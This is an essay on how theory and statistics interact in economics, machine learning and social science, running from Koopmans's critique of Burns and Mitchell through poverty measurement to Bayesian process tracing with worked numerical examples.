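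Some statistical results depend on theory more than others. In another of Koopmans's examples, this year's income and last year's both affect demand, and neither affects supply. The analyst still can't recover the demand slope. But mixing the two equations shrinks both income effects by the same factor, so their ratio is unchanged, and the analyst can learn from the data, for example, that last year's income matters half as much as this year's. Even this result depends on the assumption that income doesn't affect supply. Koopmans's general rule is that analysts can learn more from the data when they can specify more in advance.

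### What Burns and Mitchell lost

Koopmans's remaining argument was that theory helps an analyst get more information from the same figures. According to Biddle (2017), in *Statistical Inference in Economics, 1920–1965*, leading statistical economists before the Second World War rejected probability theory as a source of methods. A common reason was that the months of an economic record are neither independent of one another nor a sample from a fixed population. Trygve Haavelmo answered in 1944 that they need not be, because an economist can treat the whole record as one draw from a joint probability distribution and include the dependence between months in the model. The Cowles Commission, Koopmans's research group in Chicago, built its methods on this idea.

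By that standard, Burns and Mitchell threw information away when they reduced many monthly figures to a few numbers per cycle, such as its length and height. In an economy where past values influence present decisions, small shocks accumulate, and cycles may differ greatly in length even if the economy's structure has not changed. Burns and Mitchell were surprised to find that random differences between cycles almost hid any trend, since economic organisation had changed thoroughly over the period. Koopmans suspected that their measures partly explained this result.

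He also found a bias in their average cycles. If an analyst defines peaks and troughs as the highest and lowest points of a jumpy series, the average peak will be too high and the average trough too low. The cycles then look more like triangles with sharp corners than smooth waves. This matters to economists because a wave suggests an economy that swings around a natural level, while a triangle suggests one that moves steadily in one direction until it hits a limit.

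The theory missing here is statistical, and spotting this bias requires no economics, because the highest point of any noisy series tends to be too high. Deciding how shocks enter an economy, however, requires assumptions about who responds to what and how quickly. Koopmans conceded that analysts often cannot test such assumptions on the same data, and that any conclusions relying on them are only as good as the assumptions.

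### Vining's reply and Mitchell's defenders

Mitchell was ill and died in October 1948, so Rutledge Vining, a junior researcher at the Bureau, replied on its behalf in 1949. Fucidji and Neris quote him at length in *Another look at Wesley C. Mitchell's Economic Methodology*. Vining granted at once that any discerning observer approaches the material with some theoretical framework. He thought the dispute was about "the nature of the entity" whose behaviour economists should explain. Koopmans wanted to derive booms and slumps from the decisions of consumers and firms. Vining thought it conceivable that an economy behaves in ways that nobody can deduce from the motives of its members, much as a biologist might say of an organism. He added that Koopmans had prescribed the mathematical form of a theory without much economic content, and had given no evidence that it worked. He also thought elaborate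 tests were out of place in a book whose purpose was to find hypotheses.

Koopmans answered that economists have an advantage over physicists, who for a long time could doubt that molecules existed. Economists are among the "molecules" of economic life, and can study the others through introspection, interviews, questionnaires and small experiments. Vining was not persuaded that knowledge of the parts would add up to knowledge of the whole. Orozco Espinel's *Rigorism and Abstraction* quotes Koopmans admitting the "insufficiency and inconclusiveness" of quantitative economics' results so far. The French econometrician Edmond Malinvaud, looking back in 1972, judged that Vining's defence had been well founded, because economists then knew too little about fluctuations to specify the behaviour behind them.

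Vining's objection does not weaken the argument about identification. To estimate the slope of demand, an analyst needs a claim such as that rain shifts supply but not demand, whether the analyst takes individuals or markets as the basic unit. That claim is about a market, so someone who thinks markets have behavior of their own, distinct from that of individuals, could accept it. Koopmans showed that measurement needs domain theory when the aim is to learn how people will respond to a change. He did much less to show that the theory has to begin with individuals.

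Fucidji and Neris defend Mitchell on other grounds. They argue that he had a theory all along, taken from the economist Thorstein Veblen. Veblen distinguished making goods from making money, and Mitchell traced business cycles to the habits and institutions of a money economy, such as profit-seeking firms and banks. He had surveyed nine existing theories of the cycle in a 1913 book, and Fucidji and Neris say he and Burns matched the variables in that literature with the available records. On their reading, Mitchell kept theory in the background while he gathered data, to leave room for discoveries.

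This shows that Mitchell was not a naive collector of facts. It also supports Koopmans, because theories did guide the choice of series. They still disagree over whether Burns and Mitchell should have argued for their choices in print, where readers could dispute them. Koopmans seems right that a few lines were not enough.

The Bureau and the Cowles Commission were also competing for prestige and for grants from the same foundations. Milton Friedman, a former student of Burns and Mitchell, wrote to the Rockefeller Foundation in 1947 that he expected the Commission's experiment to fail because its staff were mostly mathematicians and statisticians, not economists. Dimand and Rivot (2021), in *From "science as measurement" to "measurement and theory"*, argue that the confrontations at Chicago contributed to the Commission's move to Yale in 1955.

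### No free lunch

Someone who only wants to predict can accept everything Koopmans wrote about identification and still do without a theory, because the slope of −0.5 predicts well in an undisturbed market. The no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert published in 1996, challenge even prediction without a theory.

For example, two forecasters see whether Monday and Tuesday were wet or dry and have to predict Wednesday's weather. There are eight possible sequences for the three days. One forecaster always predicts the same weather as Tuesday's, and the other always predicts the opposite.

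| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | "Same as Tuesday" | "Opposite of Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | dry | dry | right | wrong |
| dry | dry | wet | wrong | right |
| dry | wet | dry | wrong | right |
| dry | wet | wet | right | wrong |
| wet | dry | dry | right | wrong |
| wet | dry | wet | wrong | right |
| wet | wet | dry | wrong | right |
| wet | wet | wet | right | wrong |

Any forecaster who predicts Wednesday's weather from Monday's and Tuesday's is right in four of the eight possible sequences of wet and dry days, because Wednesday can be wet or dry whatever happened on the first two days. If all eight sequences are equally likely, no method of learning from the first two days beats any other on the third. Wolpert proved more generally that all learning methods do equally well on cases they have not seen, when performance is averaged evenly over all possible worlds.

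People still prefer to forecast "same as Tuesday" because weather tends to persist. That preference is an inductive bias, and it does not come from the record of Monday and Tuesday. But the theorem also depends on an assumption, because its average treats the eight sequences as equally likely. That would make the weather a series of coin tosses, which hardly anybody who collects weather records believes. The theorem shows that a forecaster needs some assumption, but a very modest one may be enough.

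Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald made a more careful reply in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (2021). The theorems treat a learning method as something that takes in data and gives out predictions, so that any bias has to be hidden inside it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model, which here means a class of candidate rules. Such a method can have a guarantee relative to the class. Suppose that a forecaster considers $m$ rules, tests them on $n$ cases drawn independently from the same source as the future ones, and keeps the rule with the fewest mistakes. Then a standard result in learning theory gives, with probability at least 95%,

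$$\text{error of chosen rule} \le \text{error of best rule in the class} + \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2m}{0.05}}$$

With the two weather rules and 10,000 cases, the last term is about 0.03, so the chosen rule will make mistakes at most about three percentage points more often than the better of the two. With a hundred rules, the margin is still about four points. This holds in every climate, including one where the weather is as random as a coin toss, although there even the best rule is wrong half the time. The theorems therefore do not make all methods equally arbitrary, but the user still has to choose the class of rules, and the guarantee does not cover that choice.

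Whether the choice of class amounts to domain theory depends on what the user assumes in making it. Someone who picks the two weather rules assumes something about weather. An engineer who picks a network for images needs to assume something only about images, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to belong to the same thing. Termine and colleagues can therefore accept the no-free-lunch theorems and still hold that building a machine-learning model is "theory-indifferent".

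### Andrews on the theory-free ideal

Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, rejects the "theory-free ideal", the belief that scientists should reduce or even remove theory in empirical research. Andrews defines theory broadly, to include any domain knowledge and any prior conception of the thing under study, and argues that scientists who believe in the ideal still rely on theory but stop noticing their assumptions and mistake arbitrary choices for discoveries.

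The main argument for this view goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. No number of past sunrises guarantees another one, so anyone who predicts tomorrow's relies on something besides the observations. Even counting the sunrises as cases of the same event requires a concept of a sunrise. Machine learning also generalises from a limited number of cases, so Andrews concludes that it too must rest on theory, and cites the no-free-lunch theorems in support.

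The conclusion is broader than the argument allows. Hume and Wolpert give reasons to think that every generalisation needs some assumption, which few people dispute, but they do not show that the assumption must be about the thing the data describe, such as proteins or prices. The philosophers Andrews criticises often make a narrower claim than the one Hume's argument defeats. Srećković, Berber and Filipović, for example, call machine learning "theory-agnostic" because its users make no prior assumptions about the mechanism behind the phenomenon. Preferring smooth curves is an assumption, but someone can make it while knowing nothing about the mechanism.

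The case for domain theory therefore rests on Andrews's two examples. One is AlphaFold 2, the version of DeepMind's protein program that shared in a Nobel Prize. A protein is a chain built from twenty kinds of amino acid, and the way the chain folds determines what the protein does. Andrews shows how much biology the designers used:

- **Evolution.** The program lines up the chain with related chains from other organisms. If two distant positions tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein.
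- **Known structures.** It also receives the measured shapes of a few similar proteins.
- **Chemistry.** During training, the designers penalised predictions that put parts of the chain at the wrong angle or broke the geometry of chemical bonds.

DeepMind also entered AlphaFold 2 in a contest that compared its predictions with structures that laboratories had determined by experiment. Andrews infers that ambitious uses of machine learning succeed because of the conceptual resources that people put into them. The example shows that theory helped, or at least that a very successful team thought it would. Whether theory was necessary depends on how well a program without that biology would do, and DeepMind's later work is a partial test. AlphaFold 3, which Abramson and colleagues described in 2024, still uses related chains, but its designers removed the special penalties for bond geometry and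 reported better accuracy. So at least some of the chemistry in AlphaFold 2 was unnecessary.

Andrews's other example is of a failure. Biologists can now measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of perhaps a million cells. To interpret the data, many of them first compress it to a few tens of dimensions, then use a program such as UMAP, which tries to keep cells with similar gene activity together, to produce a flat, coloured plot. They read the clumps in the plot as kinds of cell. Supporters recommend this standard procedure because it follows the data and involves little human judgement.

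Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested the procedure in 2021 on a shape they already knew. Andrews reports that nobody could have recognised the shape from the plot, and that the procedure had added groupings that were not in the original. Chari and Pachter's wider analyses found that it preserved neither the distances between points nor their overall arrangement. Biologists who trusted the groupings could therefore have been describing products of the software.

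This is better evidence than AlphaFold that hidden assumptions do harm. Any method that reduces thousands of dimensions to two must distort some distances to preserve others, and its users had not decided which distances mattered. But Chari and Pachter found the fault using geometry, and someone who knew no biology could have run the same test. So far the lesson is the one Koopmans drew from the average peaks, that users ought to know a procedure's statistical properties.

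The remedy that Chari and Pachter recommend relies on domain theory. Researchers should decide in advance which features of the cells they want to study, and state what makes two cells count as similar. One biologist may count cells as similar if they belong to the same tissue, and another if they are at the same stage of development. The same measurements will then produce different plots, and neither plot is wrong. Which one to use depends on the question the researcher is asking about the cells.

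## The view that meaning must be settled before anything is counted

Biologists can choose what makes two cells similar without affecting the cells, but people classify themselves and each other and act on those classifications. A woman who thinks that only disreputable people go to a clinic may stay away from it, however the health ministry classifies it. Interpretive social scientists therefore conclude that researchers have to find out what things mean to the people they study before they can usefully count anything.

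### Blumer's objection to variables

The sociologist Herbert Blumer made this case in his presidential address to the American Sociological Society, *Sociological Analysis and the "Variable"* (1956), which criticised what he called variable analysis. In this kind of analysis, a researcher picks something that is supposed to act on people, such as a business slump, and a behaviour it is supposed to affect, such as divorce. After allowing for other influences, the researcher concludes that the first changed the second. Blumer objected that a slump does not affect a marriage until the husband and wife have interpreted it. One couple may treat a lost job as the man's failure, and another as bad luck shared with their neighbours.

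Blumer's main example is a birth control programme and a country's birth rate. A researcher can measure the programme by the number of people who visit its clinics and take the birth rate from official records. But what the programme is in practice depends on whether people can read the leaflets, how the staff behave, what local notables say about the clinics and what people think it means to be seen there. The birth rate in turn reflects ideas about manliness, the value people place on children, pressure from relatives and the layout of the home. A correlation between the two figures connects what Blumer called "abbreviated terms of reference". It may be accurate for one country in one decade and still not explain why the programme worked or whether it would work in a neighbouring country. Deaton and Cartwright later made a similar point about support factors in trials.

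Blumer expected the reply that researchers could measure the interpretation and add it to the equation as another variable. He argued that if the interpretation only passes on the programme's influence, adding it explains nothing. If people instead construct the meaning for themselves, what goes into it differs from case to case and shifts while they are still making up their minds, so it has no constant quality to measure. This seems too strong, because a researcher can ask women whether they think respectable people use the clinic, and their answers may predict attendance quite well, even though they don't reveal how the women came to think so.

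Blumer also conceded that where people already share a fixed interpretation, a researcher can leave it out and report that one thing follows another. He even thought that variable analysis could uncover settled patterns of interpretation that close observation would miss. But he warned that "anything that is defined may be redefined", so a reported relation may change when the meaning does. His objection to variable analysis therefore depends partly on how often meanings are settled. He said that cases in which people have to work out a new meaning were "obviously increasing", but offered no evidence.

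### Can anyone check an interpretation?

Blumer wanted researchers to know an activity as closely as the people engaged in it. Critics object that two observers may give different accounts of the same village, and that there is no way to decide between them. A dispute about Wikipedia shows that such disagreements can sometimes be resolved.

Wikipedia relies on bots, which are programs that edit pages automatically. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues counted every case of one bot undoing another's edit as conflict, and found a great deal of it. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker, who knew the Wikipedia community at first hand, then followed individual cases through the logs and looked at what the bots' developers had intended. Many of the supposed fights were routine maintenance. For example, one bot marks an article as an "orphan" because no other page links to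 it. When somebody adds a link, a second bot correctly removes the mark. Geiger and Halfaker sorted the cases into kinds, counted again, and found that only about 1% could count as conflict.

Anyone who doubts this interpretation can open the same logs, so it was as easy to check as most statistics. Checking was easier because software has documented purposes that developers can explain. People's motives are often harder to establish. The philosopher Charles Taylor accepted in 1971 that a researcher can defend a reading of a social practice only by appealing to other readings, so some disagreements may have no neutral test. Interpretive researchers have since adopted more practical safeguards, such as showing their analysis to the people it describes, arguing through disagreements with colleagues and recording why they made each decision. These steps catch careless readings, but they are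 less useful when a whole community shares a flattering account of itself.

Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba hold that all social research, including interpretation, follows one logic of inference. They discuss an example that the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made famous, of a wink that looks exactly like a twitch, and argue that a researcher who mistook twitches for winks would make predictions about social life that kept failing. Interpretivists such as Dvora Yanow and Peregrine Schwartz-Shea reply that rules for testing a claim apply only after its terms are fixed, while the purpose of fieldwork is to learn which terms the people themselves use. The Wikipedia case supports both sides. Geiger and Halfaker could not have reached the figure of 1% without knowing what an orphan mark was for, but the figure is an ordinary measurement that other people can repeat.

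Similar mistakes are easy to make with any data people leave online. One analysis of Facebook found that weak ties (acquaintances rather than close friends) did not help people find jobs, which contradicted earlier research. Eszter Hargittai, a sociologist, pointed out that people may not use Facebook to ask acquaintances about jobs. Nikolitsa Grigoropoulou and Mario Small argued in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2022 that qualitative research can prevent some of these errors by helping researchers judge the quality of large data sets, design their analyses and interpret the results. Others want data scientists to go further and write down the assumptions they bring from their own lives, as many ethnographers do. Grigoropoulou and Small's proposal is easier to defend, because a researcher can compare the results with and without the qualitative work.

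### What a poverty rate measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. Nancy Cartwright and Norman Bradburn argue in *A Theory of Measurement* that researchers have to say what the concept covers, choose a mathematical form that suits it, and find a procedure that produces the numbers. They call concepts such as poverty and disability "Ballung concepts", after a German word for a congested urban area with no clear edge. The things that belong under such a concept resemble each other in various ways without sharing any one feature, so a precise definition captures only part of the concept's meaning.

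The United States government publishes two definitions of poverty every year, most recently in the Census Bureau report by Bijou and Shrider (2026), *Poverty in the United States*. Mollie Orshansky of the Social Security Administration devised the thresholds for the official measure in the early 1960s. There was no agreed standard for adequate housing or transport, but the Department of Agriculture had worked out the cost of a minimal diet. Families at the time spent about a third of their income on food, so she multiplied that cost by three. The government has raised the thresholds with prices ever since. In 2025, a family of four counted as poor if its cash income before tax was below about $32,970.

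The Supplemental Poverty Measure, which dates from 2011, starts from what families now spend on food, clothing, housing, utilities, telephone and internet. Officials take the median, multiply it by 0.83 for a low budget and then by 1.2 for other needs, which brings them back almost exactly to the median, and adjust for local housing costs. On the income side they add tax credits and benefits such as food assistance, and subtract taxes, the costs of working and medical bills. The Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026) gives these rates:

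| People in poverty, 2025 | Official | Supplemental |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10.2% | 13.1% |
| Under 18 | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| 18 to 64 | 9.2% | 12.3% |
| 65 and over | 9.8% | 15.4% |

Children are the poorest age group on the official poverty measure, while old people are the poorest on the supplemental one, largely because their medical bills are high. Somebody has to decide whether a pensioner is poor if her income is above the threshold but she spends much of it on medicine, and more data on pensioners would not settle that.

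The two measures also differ on whether poverty is falling. The official rate fell from 10.7% in 2024, while the supplemental rate did not change significantly. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Official Poverty Measure and Anchored Supplemental Poverty Measure Show Poverty Rate Declined* (2026) attributes most of this difference to the supplemental thresholds, which rose partly because families had been spending more on basic needs in earlier years. When the Census Bureau raises the supplemental thresholds only with prices, poverty falls from 13.0% to 12.6%. Someone who thinks being poor means being unable to afford a fixed set of goods should prefer this version, while someone who thinks it means falling well behind what is normal has a reason to prefer the standard one.

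Some faults in a measure have nothing to do with the concept, so statisticians who disagree about what poverty is can agree that they are mistakes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reissued the supplemental thresholds for 2019 to 2024 because of coding errors, according to a note on the previous year's edition of the Census Bureau's *Poverty in the United States*. The survey behind both measures also misses income. It accounted for about $42 billion of food assistance in 2025, while the programme's own records show about $96 billion.

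The choice of mathematical form is less visible. Suppose the poverty line is 100 and two people have 50 and 95. If a government takes 5 from the poorer person and gives it to the other, they have 45 and 100, and the number of poor people falls from two to one. The total shortfall stays at 55. The sum of the squared shortfalls, which gives more weight to the very poor, rises from $50^2 + 5^2 = 2525$ to $55^2 = 3025$. So poverty has halved, stayed the same or risen, depending on the measure. Cartwright and Bradburn point out that anybody who thinks such a transfer does not relieve poverty should not measure poverty by counting the poor.

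Even a plain question can have more than one meaning. In the late 1970s, two American surveys gave different unemployment rates for young people. People without jobs count as unemployed only if they are looking for work. One survey asked the young people themselves, and the other often asked their parents. Cartwright and Bradburn report that parents apparently had a stricter idea of what counts as looking.

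A practical statistician might answer that a crude measure can still be useful. The official poverty rate for people aged 65 and over fell from 28.5% in 1966 to 14.6% in 1974, mainly because the government expanded Social Security, so Orshansky's rough thresholds did register a real change. The thresholds may well predict hunger or illness too. Cartwright and Bradburn accept much of this, and they regard successful prediction as one of the main reasons to think a concept picks out something real. But they add that the successful concept may no longer be the one people had in mind, and that findings about it do not automatically apply to other things called poverty.

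The reply is strongest where a measure guides policy. The official poverty measure leaves out tax credits, so it cannot show their direct effect. Child poverty reached its lowest recorded rate in 2025 on the official measure, but in 2021 on the supplemental measure. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Supplemental Poverty Measure Reveals That Child Poverty Hit Record Low in 2021* attributes the 2021 low to a larger child tax credit and other pandemic relief. A legislator who relied on the official rate to judge that tax credit would have been misled, however well the rate predicts illness.

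### The society that a regression describes

Blumer worried about what goes into a variable. The sociologist Andrew Abbott looked at the equation that joins variables together. Abbott (1988), in *Transcending General Linear Reality*, argues that many of his colleagues had come to believe that society works in the way their regressions do. In its general form, the model says that

$$X_t = X_{t-1}B + U$$

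Each row of $X_t$ describes one case, such as a person or a country, at time $t$. The matrix $B$ holds the weights, the same for every row, that turn this year's attributes into next year's, and $U$ holds the errors. Abbott sets aside the usual statistical assumptions about $U$ and asks what the social world would have to be like for the rest of the equation to describe it.

For a regression model to describe the social world literally, that world would have to consist of fixed units whose attributes change. Abbott discusses a study of how well occupations kept their workers over twenty-year periods from 1920 onwards. Accountants began that period mostly as independent auditors and ended it in large organisations, where they did nearly as much tax work and corporate planning as auditing, but the census went on calling them accountants. Company mergers cause a similar problem, because a merger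 removes two cases from the sample and adds a new one, which no column of $X$ can represent as a change in an attribute.

Each attribute would also need to have only one effect on any other. Unemployment may reduce burglary, since more people are at home to guard their things, and may increase it, since people without wages need money. A single coefficient gives the sum of the two effects, which may be close to zero even when both are strong. David Cantor and Kenneth Land separated them in 1985 by arguing that savings and benefits protect people at first, so the need for money shows up a year later. This is sensible, but it comes from a belief about how families cope with losing a job.

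The order of events would not matter either. Suppose that anyone who commits many crimes two years running becomes a criminal for life. One man was arrested often both last year and this year, and another was arrested often only this year. If their attributes this year are identical, the equation gives the same forecast for both. An analyst can add last year's record, but the number of possible histories grows quickly with each year added. If people can be in any of five states and the last three years matter, there are $5^3 = 125$ possible histories, and the analyst has to estimate which state people move to next from each.

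Finally, an attribute would have to mean the same thing in every setting. Abbott borrows a comparison by the political scientist Robert Bates. Southern Nigeria and Kenya both had marketing boards, which bought crops from farmers at set prices. In Nigeria the government had set up the palm oil board with merchants, and the growers were villagers with few other crops to sell, so the state taxed them heavily. Kenya's wheat farmers, who were few and rich, had set up their board themselves. Some of the country's leaders had money in wheat, and the farmers got good prices and subsidies. A variable for "has a marketing board" would treat the two countries as alike.

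Statisticians can reply that regression allows for context through product terms, which let the effect of one variable depend on another. The tests of the pay equation on census data did something like this when they rejected the assumption that pay rises along parallel curves for more and less educated workers. So an analyst can sometimes discover from the data that this part of Abbott's picture is false. His point is stronger for small samples. One study he examines describes thirty African countries with nine variables. A regression of one variable on the other eight, with a product term for every pair of the eight, would need 37 coefficients, too many to estimate from a single year of data on thirty countries.

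Abbott still recommends formal methods to sociologists. One compares whole careers by finding the smallest weighted total of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of events into another. He admits that this method has assumptions of its own. In his work on how occupations became professions, he had to treat each profession as developing independently, which he did not believe.

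Abbott also says that using regression does not require these beliefs. A careful analyst can start from a quite different account of how people behave, work out which straight-line relations it implies, and use regression to check for them. Abbott criticizes people who skip the first step, and quotes a standard textbook by Hubert Blalock: "These regression equations are the 'laws' of a science." His concession matters for the claim that statistics is itself a theory of society, because on his account the theory lies in one way of reading the equation. He thinks that reading was common in the leading journals of the 1980s.

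### From averages to theories of people

The habit is much older than regression in sociology. Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer, introduced the "average man" in 1835. Astronomers knew that repeated measurements of one star scatter around its true position in a bell-shaped curve. In the 1840s Quetelet took the chest measurements of 5,738 Scottish soldiers and found that they followed much the same curve around an average of about 40 inches. They looked, he thought, like the results of clumsily measuring one man thousands of times. In both cases a statistician can write

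$$x_i = \mu + e_i$$

For a star, $\mu$ is its real position and $e_i$ is the error in measurement $i$. For the soldiers, $\mu$ is an average and $e_i$ is the amount by which soldier $i$ differs from it. Quetelet treated the second case like the first, as if nature had been aiming at 40 inches and individual men were its errors. But a bell curve also appears when many small independent causes add up in each man, without any target, so the measurements could not favor his explanation over this one.

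Quetelet also gave the average man a "propensity to crime", which he calculated from the number of people accused at each age. If one person in a thousand commits a crime each year, everyone may have the same slight inclination, or a few people may have a strong one. Wilhelm Lexis, a German economist, found a partial test in the 1870s. If everyone has the same constant and independent chance $p$, the yearly rate in a population of $n$ should vary with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a million people and a chance of one in a thousand, the yearly number of crimes should usually stay between about 937 and 1,063. Lexis found that the proportion of boys among newborn babies varied about as much as this kind of formula implies, while most other social rates varied more. Statistics thus helped to refute the simplest version of Quetelet's claim about people, that everyone has the same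 constant chance of committing a crime.

Alain Desrosières, a French statistician who wrote a history of his profession, thought that quantifying means first agreeing on a convention and then measuring. Once statistical offices have used the convention for long enough, people treat what it measures as something that was always there. He thought such things become real through use. The US poverty line, for example, began as a rule of thumb about food, and it now helps to determine who qualifies for several government programmes.

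The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that classifications can also change the people classified, which he called a "looping effect". His best-known case is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few American psychiatrists began to diagnose it again after decades of neglect. Unhappy people learned how such patients behaved, and more of them came to behave that way. The early patients had two or three personalities. Within about a decade, Hacking reports, the average was 17, and doctors had revised their idea of the disorder to match. The growing number of patients could be explained by doctors noticing people whom they had previously missed, but that does not explain the growing number of personalities in each patient well. Looping is a serious problem for anyone who fits a model to such records, since the model assumes that the category stays the same. It probably matters much less for a category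 like age.

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist, made the most specific claim about statistics turning into theory. In *From Tools to Theories* (1991) he argued that psychologists first adopted statistical methods for their own data and then proposed that the mind works by the same methods. One of his examples is signal detection theory, which Wilson Tanner and John Swets developed in the 1950s to explain how people see faint lights, and which psychologists also applied to hearing. Earlier psychologists had mostly assumed a threshold below which a person notices nothing. Tanner and Swets assumed that noise in the nervous system is always present, that a signal adds to it, and that the person says "yes" whenever the total passes some criterion. This closely resembles the way a statistician decides between two hypotheses while balancing two kinds of error. In a hearing test, if $H$ is the proportion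 of faint tones that the listener reports, $F$ is the proportion of silences that he or she reports as tones, and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, the listener's sensitivity is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

A cautious listener might have $H = 0.50$ and $F = 0.16$, and an eager one $H = 0.84$ and $F = 0.50$. Both have a $d'$ of about 1, so they hear equally well and differ only in how willing they are to say "yes".

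Gigerenzer's other main example is Harold Kelley's 1967 theory of how people explain behaviour. Kelley proposed that ordinary people reason in a way that resembles analysis of variance, Fisher's method for dividing the variation in a set of results among its possible sources. To work out why Paul enjoyed a film, they consider whether other people enjoyed it, whether Paul enjoys most films and whether he enjoyed it when he saw it again.

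The timing supports Gigerenzer. Both theories appeared after American psychologists had made significance testing a routine part of their training. Louis Thurstone had published mathematics close to that of signal detection in 1927, before psychologists used such tests, but he did not go on to describe perception as a choice between two kinds of error. This is good evidence about where the ideas came from, but as Gigerenzer recognised, it doesn't show that they are wrong. Signal detection theory later did well in experiments. When listeners have a reason to say "yes" more often, their hits and false alarms tend to rise together along the curve that the theory predicts.

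Kelley's theory did less well. In an experiment Leslie McArthur published in 1972, information about how other people had reacted influenced explanations much less than the other two kinds did. Gigerenzer also noticed that the theory, like the analysis of variance it came from, starts with data that have already been collected. Psychologists who tested it usually gave people the relevant facts ready-made. Such experiments can show how people weigh the facts they are given, but not how Paul's friends would have decided what to ask him, or whether they would have asked him anything.

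## The view that both kinds of evidence can be combined in one calculation

King, Keohane and Verba argued in *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994) that qualitative and quantitative research share a single logic of inference. They held that researchers of both kinds should work out a theory's observable implications, collect as many observations of those implications as possible, and report how uncertain their conclusions are. They complained that qualitative political scientists generally neglected the last step.

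Many qualitative researchers replied that this shared logic was really the logic of regression. Henry Brady and David Collier edited the best-known reply, *Rethinking Social Inquiry* (2004), in which they and Jason Seawright distinguished two kinds of observation. A data-set observation is a row in a table, with a value for each variable, and is useful only alongside many other rows. A causal-process observation is information about how something happened, such as the minutes of a meeting. A single causal-process observation may be enough to rule out an explanation, as epidemiologists like John Snow, who traced cholera to dirty water, understood. Advice to collect more observations therefore suits data-set observations much better than causal-process observations.

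Both sides wanted researchers to use tables and meeting minutes together, but neither gave a rule for how far the minutes of one meeting should change a conclusion drawn from a table of a hundred countries. Several political scientists have since proposed turning both kinds of evidence into probabilities and applying Bayes's rule.

### Clues as probabilities

Process tracing means testing an explanation of one case by looking for the traces its mechanism would leave. In 1997, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera named four such tests. In a hoop test, the researcher looks for something that should certainly be there if the explanation is true, so not finding it greatly weakens the explanation. In a smoking-gun test, the researcher looks for something that hardly anything else could have produced. Finding it strongly supports the explanation, while not finding it barely weakens it. A doubly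 decisive test gives strong evidence whether or not the researcher finds the trace, and a straw-in-the-wind test gives weak evidence either way.

*Integrated Inferences*, a book by the political scientists Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs, has a chapter called *Bayesian Answers* that puts such tests into numbers. One of its examples is an authoritarian government that fell after an economic crisis. According to the theory, the crisis brought it down by leaving it unable to pay its supporters. Let $p$ be the researcher's confidence in this explanation before looking, $\phi_1$ the probability of finding a clue if the explanation is true, and $\phi_0$ the probability of finding it if the explanation is false. Once the researcher finds the clue, Bayes's rule gives

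$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{clue}) = \frac{\phi_1 p}{\phi_1 p+\phi_0(1-p)}$$

Suppose the researcher gives the explanation a probability of 0.5 and searches for a letter in which a general says that the army changed sides because its pay had stopped. Few generals write such things down, so the probability of finding a letter might be 0.3 if the explanation is true and 0.05 if it is false. Finding a letter raises the researcher's confidence to $0.15/0.175 = 0.86$, while not finding one lowers it only to $0.35/0.825 = 0.42$. Such a letter is a smoking gun, though a researcher who started at 0.1 would still reach only 0.4 after finding it.

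A hoop test has the opposite pattern. *Bayesian Answers* considers a clue with a probability of 0.999 if the hypothesis is true and 0.333 if it is false. For the fallen government, this might be any sign that payments to supporters had dropped. Finding the clue raises a researcher's probability for the hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.75, and failing to find it lowers that probability from 0.5 to less than 0.002.

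The same arithmetic helps a researcher decide what to look for. Suppose the probability of finding one clue is 0.99 if the hypothesis is true and 0.01 if it is false, and the probabilities for another clue are 0.099 and 0.001. Each clue is 99 times as likely if the hypothesis is true, so finding either would support it equally. Starting from even odds, however, searching for the first clue removes nearly all the uncertainty on average, compared with about 5% for the second. This is because the researcher will probably not find the second clue, and its absence would barely change the odds.

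This arithmetic does not justify giving the letter a probability of 0.05 if the explanation is false. That number depends on the belief that generals who deserted for other reasons seldom blamed their pay, which the archive of this one government cannot show. The book's opening chapter, *Introduction*, argues that the value of such a clue always depends on beliefs from outside the case. This complicates the hope that qualitative work can supply the theory statistics lacks, because the qualitative researcher needs domain theory too.

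### A trial and its interviews

Humphreys and Jacobs (2015), in *Mixing Methods*, combine clues from a few cases with a table of many cases in one calculation. Researchers start with beliefs about how often the cause works, how cases came to be exposed to it, and how informative the clues are, then update all of these beliefs at once. Readers can follow the main idea by hand if they treat these beliefs as exact percentages.

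Suppose that a government offers a training course to unemployed people chosen by lot. Six months later, 60% of the trained people have jobs, against 40% of the others, so the course raises employment by 20 percentage points on average. Humphreys and Jacobs sort cases into four types, which here are:

- **Beneficial** ($b$): people who get a job only if they take the course.
- **Destined** ($d$): people who get a job either way.
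- **Adverse** ($a$): people who get a job only if they do not take the course, perhaps because a vacancy came up while they would have been in class.
- **Chronic** ($c$): people who do not get a job either way.

The lottery makes the mix of types the same in both groups, apart from chance. Trained people with jobs are beneficial or destined, and untrained people with jobs are adverse or destined, so

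$$b+d = 0.6, \qquad a+d = 0.4, \qquad b-a = 0.2$$

We cannot learn more than this from the trial. If $d$ is 0.4, then $b$ is 0.2, nobody was harmed, and the course accounts for a third of the jobs among trained people. If $d$ is 0, then $b$ is 0.6, and the course accounts for all of those jobs but would keep 40% of people from getting jobs they would otherwise have found.

Now suppose that researchers interview the employers of trained people, and that 70% of them bring up the course certificate when they explain why they hired the person. The researchers believe that 90% of employers would mention it if the course had made the difference, and 10% would mention it if they would have hired the person anyway. If $s$ is the share of these jobs that the course caused, then

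$$0.9s + 0.1(1-s) = 0.7, \qquad s = 0.75$$

So $b$ is 75% of 0.6, or 0.45, and $a$ is 0.25. A course that looked like a modest success would leave a quarter of people worse off.

A colleague might object that employers are often polite about certificates, and that half of those who would have hired the person anyway would still mention one. Replacing 0.1 with 0.5 gives $s = 0.5$.

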